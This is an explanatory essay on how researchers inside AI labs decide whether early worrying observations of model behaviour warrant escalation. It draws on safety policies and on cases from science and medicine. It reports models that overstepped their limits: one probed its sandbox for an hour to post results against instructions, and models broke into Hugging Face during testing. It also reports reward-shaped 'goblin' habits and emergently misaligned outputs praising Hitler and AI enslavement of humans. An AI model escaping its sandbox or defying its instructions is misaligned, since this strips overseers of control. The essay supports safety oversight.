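# How researchers inside an AI lab informally decide that an early result warrants escalation

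## The time before formal safety rules apply

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, test those models against written safety rules at set points in development. Between those tests, researchers work with the models every day, and they sometimes see worrying behavior that no test or rule covers yet. Such an observation, whether from research, training or internal use, is an early result. The researcher who makes it has to decide whether it warrants escalation, which means telling someone beyond their immediate colleagues who has the authority to investigate, pause or disclose. The rules offer little guidance on that decision, so it depends mostly on the researcher's judgment and on how colleagues and managers respond.

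Suppose a researcher opens a transcript, the log of what a model wrote and which commands it ran, to find out why a task took so long. The model finished the task and scored well, but halfway through it ran into a block on its internet access and spent an hour looking for a way around it. Older models would have stopped and reported the problem. No test has failed, because none checks for this behavior. The researcher may have misread the log, or a colleague may have loosened the block on purpose. Or the model may have learned a behavior that will matter a good deal once thousands of copies are running.

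The nearest published case is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A limited group inside the company had monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured behavior like this, so the company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and later restored limited use. OpenAI does not say who noticed the behavior first, what that person made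 of it, or whom they told.

### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a frontier model, a very large neural network, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score usually depends on the result, so the model can learn bad methods that still produce good results.

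A company's own staff use a model to write code and run experiments long before the public sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that develops it. They think a growing number of the most capable systems will probably only ever be used inside the company. At set points, the developer also runs the model through an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. Before launch, senior staff hold a release review, where they weigh the test results against the safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

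The scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) relies on different protections at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defenses against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access. These stages can overlap, although the scheme presents them in sequence. Staff may be using one version of a model while a later version is still in training, and either version can produce an odd transcript.

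### What sets off the written rules

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules tying model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's, which it calls a responsible scaling policy, dates from September 2023. Twelve companies had such a policy by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, evaluation schedules in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and explain how they define and assess thresholds.

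A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, 2026, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic counts that threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. A single transcript provides almost no evidence of such a doubling, which means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplied effective scale by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

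Formal safety thresholds can apply during training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability, and the company paused work on it. The process worked because OpenAI had already defined the capability.

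Google DeepMind has tried to apply its safety rules earlier. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without new safeguards. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which start a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). It had already extended its safety case reviews to large internal rollouts of models past certain critical levels, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. These reviews require teams to show that they have found and reduced the risks.

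Other rules set deadlines. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal models that it has determined pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. But the policy sets no deadline for the determination itself, and Anthropic may never make one if the researcher with the odd transcript keeps quiet.

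Release is the remaining trigger, and the one the public sees most. Eadicicco (2026) reported at the end of November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Pausing general release does not by itself stop training or internal use, which produce early results.

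Even a written threshold takes judgment to apply. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both organizations had extensive internal data, far more than a researcher with one transcript has.

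The policies have also grown looser in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original Anthropic policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may be less safe. The change leaves more for people inside the company to decide case by case.

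### What the rules leave open

Training runs are the largest gap, though it is narrowing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Automated classifiers sample every token, the small units of text a model produces, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A person still has to decide what the alert means. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still developing the framework to make this settled practice.

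Models that a company builds for research and never intends to release can fall outside the rules altogether. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. European law has a similar limit. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. As The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, that duty begins when a company places a model on the market. In the 2026 breach, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and the main driver was an internal research model that had never been on sale.

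It is debatable how firm this legal boundary is. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. But a test based on placing a model on the market is harder to extend to internal use than one based on deploying it. In any case, the European duty concerns serious incidents, and an early result usually appears before anyone can tell whether one has occurred.

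Formal rules also give little guidance on behavior that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The researcher's transcript falls far short of that. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, with a choice of recipients and a promise of protection from retaliation. But if a model looks for a gap in its sandbox, that may not mean anyone has breached the policy. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects potential safety incidents, and it has a response plan for assessing their severity and notifying the right teams, but its framework doesn't define what an employee should find alarming enough to escalate.

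A company cannot write a threshold for a behavior it has never seen, and Anthropic says its looser wording keeps its risk assessment flexible. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its policy does not cover, but the people with the discretion to do so can use it only if they hear about the problem.

### From the transcript to a decision

For that to happen, an early result has to go through several steps. Someone must notice that the transcript is odd, which is hard when a model produces thousands of them and most contain something strange. Someone must then check whether the log is complete, whether the block was really in place, and whether the behavior happens again. If the result holds up, the researcher must judge it serious enough to be worth other people's time and tell someone, who has to believe it. Finally, the concern has to reach a person with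 decision rights, the settled authority to pause, stop or restart the work.

Few people have the authority to make these decisions, and most of them don't work directly with the transcripts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk assessments and the development plans that follow from them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has corporate councils, including an AGI Safety Council, approve its response plans.

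An early result can have good odds of getting through each step but much worse odds of getting through all six. If its chance were nine in ten at each step, and the steps were independent, it would get through all six about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because people who expect disbelief tend not to speak. A good team may therefore do much better than this, and a bad one much worse. The order of the steps also varies, and some researchers tell a friend at the next desk before they check anything.

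The process can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an escalation over something that turns out not to be serious, such as when a researcher halts a costly training run over a result caused by a misconfigured sandbox. A missed signal is a serious problem that someone observed but nobody escalated or acted on. A lab can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both takes better judgment or better information.

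Much of that judgment is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully state as rules. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that people can recognize a face they know among a thousand others but usually cannot explain how. Similarly, a researcher who has read many transcripts may sense that one is wrong without being able to say which line made it seem so. That sense could be very useful, but it is hard to defend in a meeting, and an outsider cannot easily tell it from anxiety.

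### The evidence

No AI company appears to have published a systematic study of how its researchers make these decisions. In 2025, when little about internal deployment was public, Stix and colleagues wrote that its governance "appears absent" and acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies organize internal deployment. More information has become public since then, chiefly through post-mortems that labs published in 2025 and 2026 and outside reviews such as METR's.

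These sources are biased toward problems that were discovered. People write post-mortems after a problem comes to light, so the accounts omit concerns that colleagues settled informally and missed signals that nobody later identified. Without those cases, it is impossible to work out what share of odd results turn out to be serious, or how often researchers judge them correctly. People writing a post-mortem also know the outcome, which makes early signs look clearer than they were. Companies write most of these accounts about themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information even from METR's review, although METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether its own findings relied on the redacted information.

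The missing evidence has to come from older fields. Physicists, biologists, doctors and engineers have had to decide for decades whether an early result warrants escalation, and some of their cases have been studied through full inquiries or controlled experiments that no AI lab can yet match. The comparison is imperfect in places. A hospital nurse sees the same kinds of decline year after year and usually learns within days whether a worry was justified. An AI researcher may study a model for only a few months before the next one replaces it, and may never learn whether a concern about it was right.

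## How researchers notice that a result is odd

A result is odd only if it differs from what someone expected. In OpenAI's sandbox case, the model spent an hour searching for a way out, which was odd because earlier models had given up at that point. A new employee who had never watched those models might have taken the same log for ordinary persistence. Researchers rarely write such expectations down. They form them by reading many transcripts, and often notice they had one only when a model does something different.

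### How experience supplies an expectation

Much of what psychologists know about this process comes from studies of firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army of how experts decide under time pressure. Each officer described a demanding incident. The interviewers then went back through it, asking what the officer had seen and heard at each moment and what else he could have done. They collected 32 incidents containing 156 decision points, moments when the officer had more than one option.

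The researchers had expected officers to weigh options against each other, but found signs of that at fewer than 12 percent of the decision points. At 127 decision points, about 81 percent, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked. Klein and colleagues built their model of recognition-primed decisions from these cases. In the model, an officer first uses the goals, the sights and sounds, and the likely causes to match the scene to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many past fires. The prototype brings to mind a list of actions, the most typical first, along with expectations about what should happen next. The officer considers the first action on its own, often by imagining how it would go, and then carries it out, adjusts it or turns to the next one.

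Researchers can notice that a result is odd only if they expected something else. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

Sometimes an officer senses a mismatch without being able to name it. One captain led his crew into a house and sprayed the flames they could see, but the water had little effect. The room was also unusually hot and quiet. He didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon after, the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense." Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a broken pattern, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. He habitually left the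 ear flaps of his mask open, which let him feel the heat and notice the quiet.

This story is limited evidence. The captain was remembering a fire from ten years earlier, and a mismatch of this kind prompted a change of plan at only three of the 156 decision points. The interviewers studied how officers decided but did not score whether they were right, and they offered their model as a hypothesis. Some of the officers also misjudged fires despite their experience. A battalion chief went up to the second floor of an old mansion about 95 percent sure that the fire was out, and then saw it coming up the only stairway. It had spread down unseen through a space inside a wall.

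AI researchers form prototypes too, but each new model can put them out of date. A new model's transcripts can then look odd only because the model is more capable, and researchers can accept as normal some behavior that would have alarmed them a year earlier. This limits how far they should trust their intuition about a new model.

### Failing to see what is in view

Expectations can also keep people from noticing that something is odd. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong color, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds at first, then for longer and longer, up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

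The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal card and 114 milliseconds for a trick card. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but even at a full second they failed to recognize about one trick card in ten. All but one of the students mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, and one student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Others compromised between red and black and reported a purple card.

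Some students said that something was wrong with a card before they could say what it was. Bruner and Postman called this a "sense of wrongness", and it could be followed by either confusion or the right answer. Six students focused on a real but minor detail, that the symbols on the card pointed the wrong way, and four of them then identified the card. A vague complaint can therefore contain correct information, as did the unease some of OpenAI's testers felt about a version of GPT-4o.

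Students recognized trick cards much faster if they had seen one before. A student who saw one at the start needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, compared with 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice on normal cards gave no such benefit. Bruner and Postman concluded that knowing such cards existed mattered more than skill with the device, although their design could not fully separate the two. If the same holds for transcripts, a team that shares examples of strange behavior should get faster at spotting more of it.

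The interpretation of the experiment is less certain than its numbers. Bruner and Postman thought that people resist seeing what they do not expect. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Horner and Tung (2011), with a mixed outcome. Their findings were "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities." People may recognize familiar things faster without resisting unfamiliar ones.

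Experts miss things even when they have time to study them. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into some of the images. Only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices who did the same task did. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.

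The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of inattentional blindness in radiology. In some of them, the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass, rather than an irrelevant one like a gorilla. The review also notes that spotting one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to spot another. Expertise does not reliably protect against these failures. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a gorilla walking through a game, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can also make the blindness worse.

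The radiologists were looking for nodules, and a researcher who opens a transcript to find out why a task ran slowly is similarly looking for delays. That researcher could overlook a password that the model was never supposed to have, and may also stop reading after finding the cause of the delay. Someone reading the same log with no particular question might be more likely to notice the password, though few people have time to read logs that way.

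### The goblins

A researcher's passing impression can add to what a company measures, as a case at OpenAI shows. In November 2025, following the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI was auditing the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked the auditors to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

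OpenAI writes that this "did not look especially alarming" at the time. It does not give the underlying rates, but a rare word can still be rare after a large rise. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175 percent rise would have brought that to fewer than three in 10,000. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and some users may have found it charming.

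A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in goblin mentions, and the company looked again. This time the analysts found that the mentions were concentrated in answers written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all answers but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy answer as in any other. If the model had picked up the habit from a fashion on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

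To look for the cause in training, the company then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the answers with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. As goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop spread the words further, because some of the rewarded answers that contained them became training examples for later models, which then produced the words even more readily. Those examples also contained an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

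OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, and the company resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction to "never talk about goblins", or about any other creature unless it was clearly relevant.

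The company knew what to count because of the researcher's hunch. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary bugs, which show up when a test score drops or a training metric jumps. No metric tracked the word "goblin", because nobody had a reason to track it until someone had seen it a few times and found it strange. Acting on the hunch also took very little effort, since the audit was already under way and the researcher only had to add two words to it.

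Neither the hunch nor the November count showed why the habit had appeared or whether it mattered. In hindsight, the rise was a sign that training was rewarding something nobody had intended, and the same mechanism could spread a worse habit than mentioning goblins. If OpenAI had traced the cause in November, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5, but it is harder to say that the company should have traced it on the evidence it had. OpenAI does not report how many other odd words staff suggested, or how many of those suggestions led to no finding, so the case does not show how often such hunches are worth following up.

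### A result that nobody predicted

The discovery of emergent misalignment also began with a small oddity, but the researchers pursued it at once. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published the finding in February 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they discovered it.

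Evans runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that was studying how much models can report about themselves. The team had fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a small dataset, using examples of people making risky choices. The models began to favor risky choices and, when asked, described their own decisions as "bold". The team next fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, without indicating that the code was unsafe. As expected, the models wrote insecure code. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, one model gave a score of 15.

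The researchers then asked the model to rate its own alignment, or how well its goals and conduct fit what people want, and it answered 40. A model's self-rating is weak evidence, but the earlier experiment had given the team some reason to take it seriously. Betley mentioned the result to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, so a safety test that looked only for such refusals would have passed it. The team then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. The model suggested taking expired medication, and it also said that AIs should enslave humans.

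The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, a model the team trained on secure code with the same prompts showed no misalignment. A model trained on examples in which users asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes also showed none.

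Before publishing, the researchers asked other people in AI safety how surprising various possible experimental results would be, without revealing which ones they had found. According to The Decoder, respondents rated the real results "highly surprising", especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was "a little survey" and that he knew of no theory that would have predicted the result.

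The poll was useful because its timing guarded against hindsight bias, which also affects post-mortems. After the paper appeared, Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that it "validates an intuition" increasingly common among alignment researchers, that alignment methods are superficial. He may well have held that view beforehand, but suspecting that alignment is shallow is very different from predicting that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Hitler. The poll recorded how few people had made that specific prediction.

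The poll was limited as evidence because the researchers chose the list of results themselves. It also could not have helped them notice anything, since they already knew the answer. A prediction can help researchers notice an odd result only if they make it before the experiment. For example, a team about to train a model on insecure code could write that the model will produce insecure code and that its answers to unrelated questions will stay the same. If the second prediction fails, the team can report a specific surprise, which is easier to defend than a feeling. However, this method works only for questions that someone thinks to ask, and few people would have thought to ask a model trained on insecure code what it does when bored.

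Surprise also depends on what researchers already know, and it fades as they learn more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes most later work on the subject as chance discoveries with no unifying principle, and investigates whether the effect would count as "emergent" from the original model's point of view. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from the training data, partly by scoring a dataset from 0 to 100 on features such as whether it teaches a coherent bad character. If forecasts like these become reliable, a model that turns hostile after such training will no longer be surprising, but it will be just as dangerous.

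### What an automatic filter leaves to people

Software can check far more data than people can read, but people set its limits based on what they expect. The hole in the ozone layer is a famous example, though the story is usually told wrong. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply in the Antarctic spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. In the popular account, NASA missed the hole because its computers had thrown out the low readings as errors. Some teaching material still repeats this, including the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*.

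In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) tried to find the source of the story that NASA's software had deleted low ozone readings, and eventually got a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that a colleague had given a mistaken answer on a television program. The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimeters thick) as possibly wrong but kept it in the record. The instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be faulty, and before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable value that low.

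The limit also reflected what the software could calculate. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software worked out ozone levels by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not reliably process anything far outside that range. Scientists had no profile for an ozone hole because they were not expecting one. Their models predicted a global loss of about 1 percent per decade, with the first signs around 40 kilometers up.

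NASA was about nine months behind, so it did not process the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984, when the number of flags jumped. By Bhartia and McPeters's account, the team found the problem within hours and was analyzing it within days. It first suspected a fault in the instrument or the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. After ruling that out, the team compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

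The mistake delayed the team by months. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference only after the station's data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's. It did so in December 1984, five months before Farman's paper came out, but the conference was not held until August 1985. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits he often told the popular version himself. He now blames the delay more on poor communication between separate groups than on faith in algorithms. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA about low readings in October 1983, but his letter went to a center that did not manage the satellite instruments.

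Farman was less kind to NASA in an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He said that NASA had been flagging something like 70 percent of that October's data and that "no-one was looking at it." Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, but they were there, and the summary from December 1984 supports them on the main point. Farman also thought the system should have reported each month how much data it had set aside, which is sound advice whichever account is right. One flagged reading among 50 million is routine, but when flags suddenly jump over a single region, someone should find out whether the instrument or the atmosphere has changed.

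## Checking for error before telling anyone

When the number of flagged ozone readings jumped, NASA's team suspected its own instrument first. Researchers in most fields do the same, because most odd results turn out to be mistakes. Checking first spares other people false alarms, but it delays telling anyone who could act on a real problem. How much checking is enough depends largely on who will hear about the result next.

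### How biologists treat a surprise

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analyzes 12 of these meetings from three laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, and 223 of them (53 percent) contradicted their predictions. They first blamed the method for 196 of these surprises (88 percent), suggesting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They explained only the other 27 by changing or reconsidering a theory.

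The scientists followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 of those happened again. They still blamed the method for 33 of the 84, but now offered a theoretical explanation for the other 51. Adding those 33 to the 70 surprises that did not recur suggests that about two-thirds of the surprises they followed up were mistakes. Blaming the method was a sensible first guess, but scientists who stopped there would have dismissed the other third. These explanations were the scientists' own, and nobody checked whether they were right.

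Repetition had a similar effect in a companion experiment, in which 32 volunteers judged whether a pill made patients happy. When the pill had no plausible way of working, they discounted strong evidence for it at first, but less after seeing 40 cases.

Related anomalies also helped. Times Higher Education reported that Dunbar told a conference he never saw scientists propose a theory because of one unexpected finding, and that they waited for a pattern. The count of 27 early theoretical explanations suggests that "never" was slightly overstated. In *How scientists think* (1997), Dunbar adds that scientists ignored a surprise early in a project if it contradicted only a working assumption they had made to get the experiment running. They paid attention if it contradicted a central belief of their field or came late in the project. AI researchers may also ignore surprises in the first weeks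 with a new model, when the test code is provisional and any oddity could be a setup problem.

At four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar counted 176 exchanges between colleagues about 18 unexpected findings (about ten each) and 23 about 22 expected ones (about one each). Concentrating on surprises helps researchers investigate them, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that produce the expected answer. If a faulty safety test indicates that a model is harmless, as everyone expected, probably nobody will look for the fault.

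Colleagues' questions could turn a puzzling result into a discovery. One junior researcher expected one kind of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but found both kinds in both places. The lab head asked how that had happened, and the researcher said he didn't know. The lab head then asked what the two kinds of cell had in common that let them into the heart. Together, the group worked out that one mechanism let the cells into an organ and a separate one started the disease. The researcher would have missed this help if he had waited to share his result until he could explain it.

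### The discovery of pulsars

In July 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, began operating a new radio telescope. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed it to find quasars, very distant and bright sources of radio waves. It produced 96 feet of paper chart a day, and she read the charts by eye. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979), she recalls that after six or eight weeks she noticed some "scruff" that looked like neither a quasar nor ordinary interference, and realized she had seen it before in the same patch of sky. According to her lecture slides, it took up about a quarter of an inch in 400 feet of chart.

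She and Hewish decided to record it again on faster-moving paper, which would show more detail. For weeks she recorded only noise, because the signal had faded. At the end of November she caught it and saw pulses one and a third seconds apart. Hewish first thought they must be man-made.

The group then checked for possible errors. The signal returned about four minutes earlier each day, in step with the stars, which ruled out most sources on Earth apart from other astronomers. The group also ruled out radar echoes from the moon, satellites in unusual orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues detected the pulses with a different telescope and receivers, so the equipment was not at fault. Another colleague measured how the signal had spread out on its way through space, which placed the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy. Hewish checked whether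 the source was on a planet orbiting a star, as it would be if aliens had sent the signal, and found only the effect of the Earth's own motion.

Just before Christmas, Bell walked in on a meeting about how to present the result. Nobody really believed that aliens had sent the signal, but nobody could prove it was natural, and the group did not decide whom to tell first. That evening she noticed scruff in a different part of the sky, and a few hours later she recorded it pulsing every 1.2 seconds. Two alien civilizations were very unlikely to be signaling the Earth at the same time and on the same frequency, so a natural source now seemed much more probable. She found two more of these signals after the holiday. The group submitted its paper at the end of January 1968, about five months after she noticed the first scruff.

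Bell Burnell rejects the complaint that the group kept the discovery secret for too long. It was never a secret within the group. Hewish knew about the signal when it was only a smudge on a chart, and the colleagues with the second telescope knew within weeks of the first pulses. The group kept the discovery from the public until they had ruled out the most likely errors.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

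The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos (particles with almost no mass) sent 730 kilometers through the Earth's crust from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. On September 23, 2011, the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would, which Einstein's theory of special relativity does not allow.

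Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) gives the exact figure as 60.7 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 for possible faults in the measurement. The combined uncertainty is about 10.1 nanoseconds (√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1). The result was six times that, or "six sigma", which made a statistical fluke extremely unlikely. But the calculation covers only the errors that someone has thought of and estimated.

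After heated discussions in early September, a majority voted to post the paper and present it in seminars, but about ten senior members of the roughly 170-person team refused to sign it. They wanted further checks that could take several months, including a second way of timing the arrivals that required painstaking measurements of cables. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," said Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign.

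The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses from CERN, which let it match each neutrino to its pulse. About 20 neutrinos again arrived early. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) said that the test ruled out one possible source of error. However, the new measurement used the same underground timing equipment, so any fault in it would have affected both results. Repetition did most to persuade Dunbar's biologists, but it is weak evidence when the equipment stays the same.

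In December the team measured an 8.3-kilometer optical fiber that carried the time from a GPS receiver down to the experiment's master clock. The signal took 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February the team had traced the delay to a badly connected cable, as Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain in the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*. Less light was reaching the clock, so it registered each signal late and the neutrinos appeared early. The clock also ran slightly fast, which partly hid the first fault. After correction, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty.

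The cable had been loose since August 2008, before the team collected any of the data it used. The team worked this out from muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and a neighboring detector called LVD. The difference between the two detectors' clocks jumped in August 2008 and returned to its earlier value when the team fixed the cable. So evidence of the fault had existed for three years before the announcement, although the physicists who made this comparison had been looking for something else.

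At the end of March 2012, OPERA's group leaders held a vote of no confidence in Antonio Ereditato, the team's spokesperson. Commissariat reported in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that 55 percent voted against him, short of the 67 percent needed to remove him. He resigned anyway, as did Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator, who had faced a similar vote.

### What OPERA's openness cost and gained

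CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, defended the announcement as good scientific practice, since the team had looked for an error for months and found none. The announcement also brought help from other experiments. ICARUS, which was under the same mountain and had its own timing system, measured seven neutrinos from the short pulses CERN had sent that autumn, and all seven traveled at a speed consistent with the speed of light. By June 2012 four experiments, including OPERA, agreed on this finding. Physicists had publicly resolved an apparent challenge to relativity in under nine months. It might also have been impossible for 170 people to keep such a result quiet for long.

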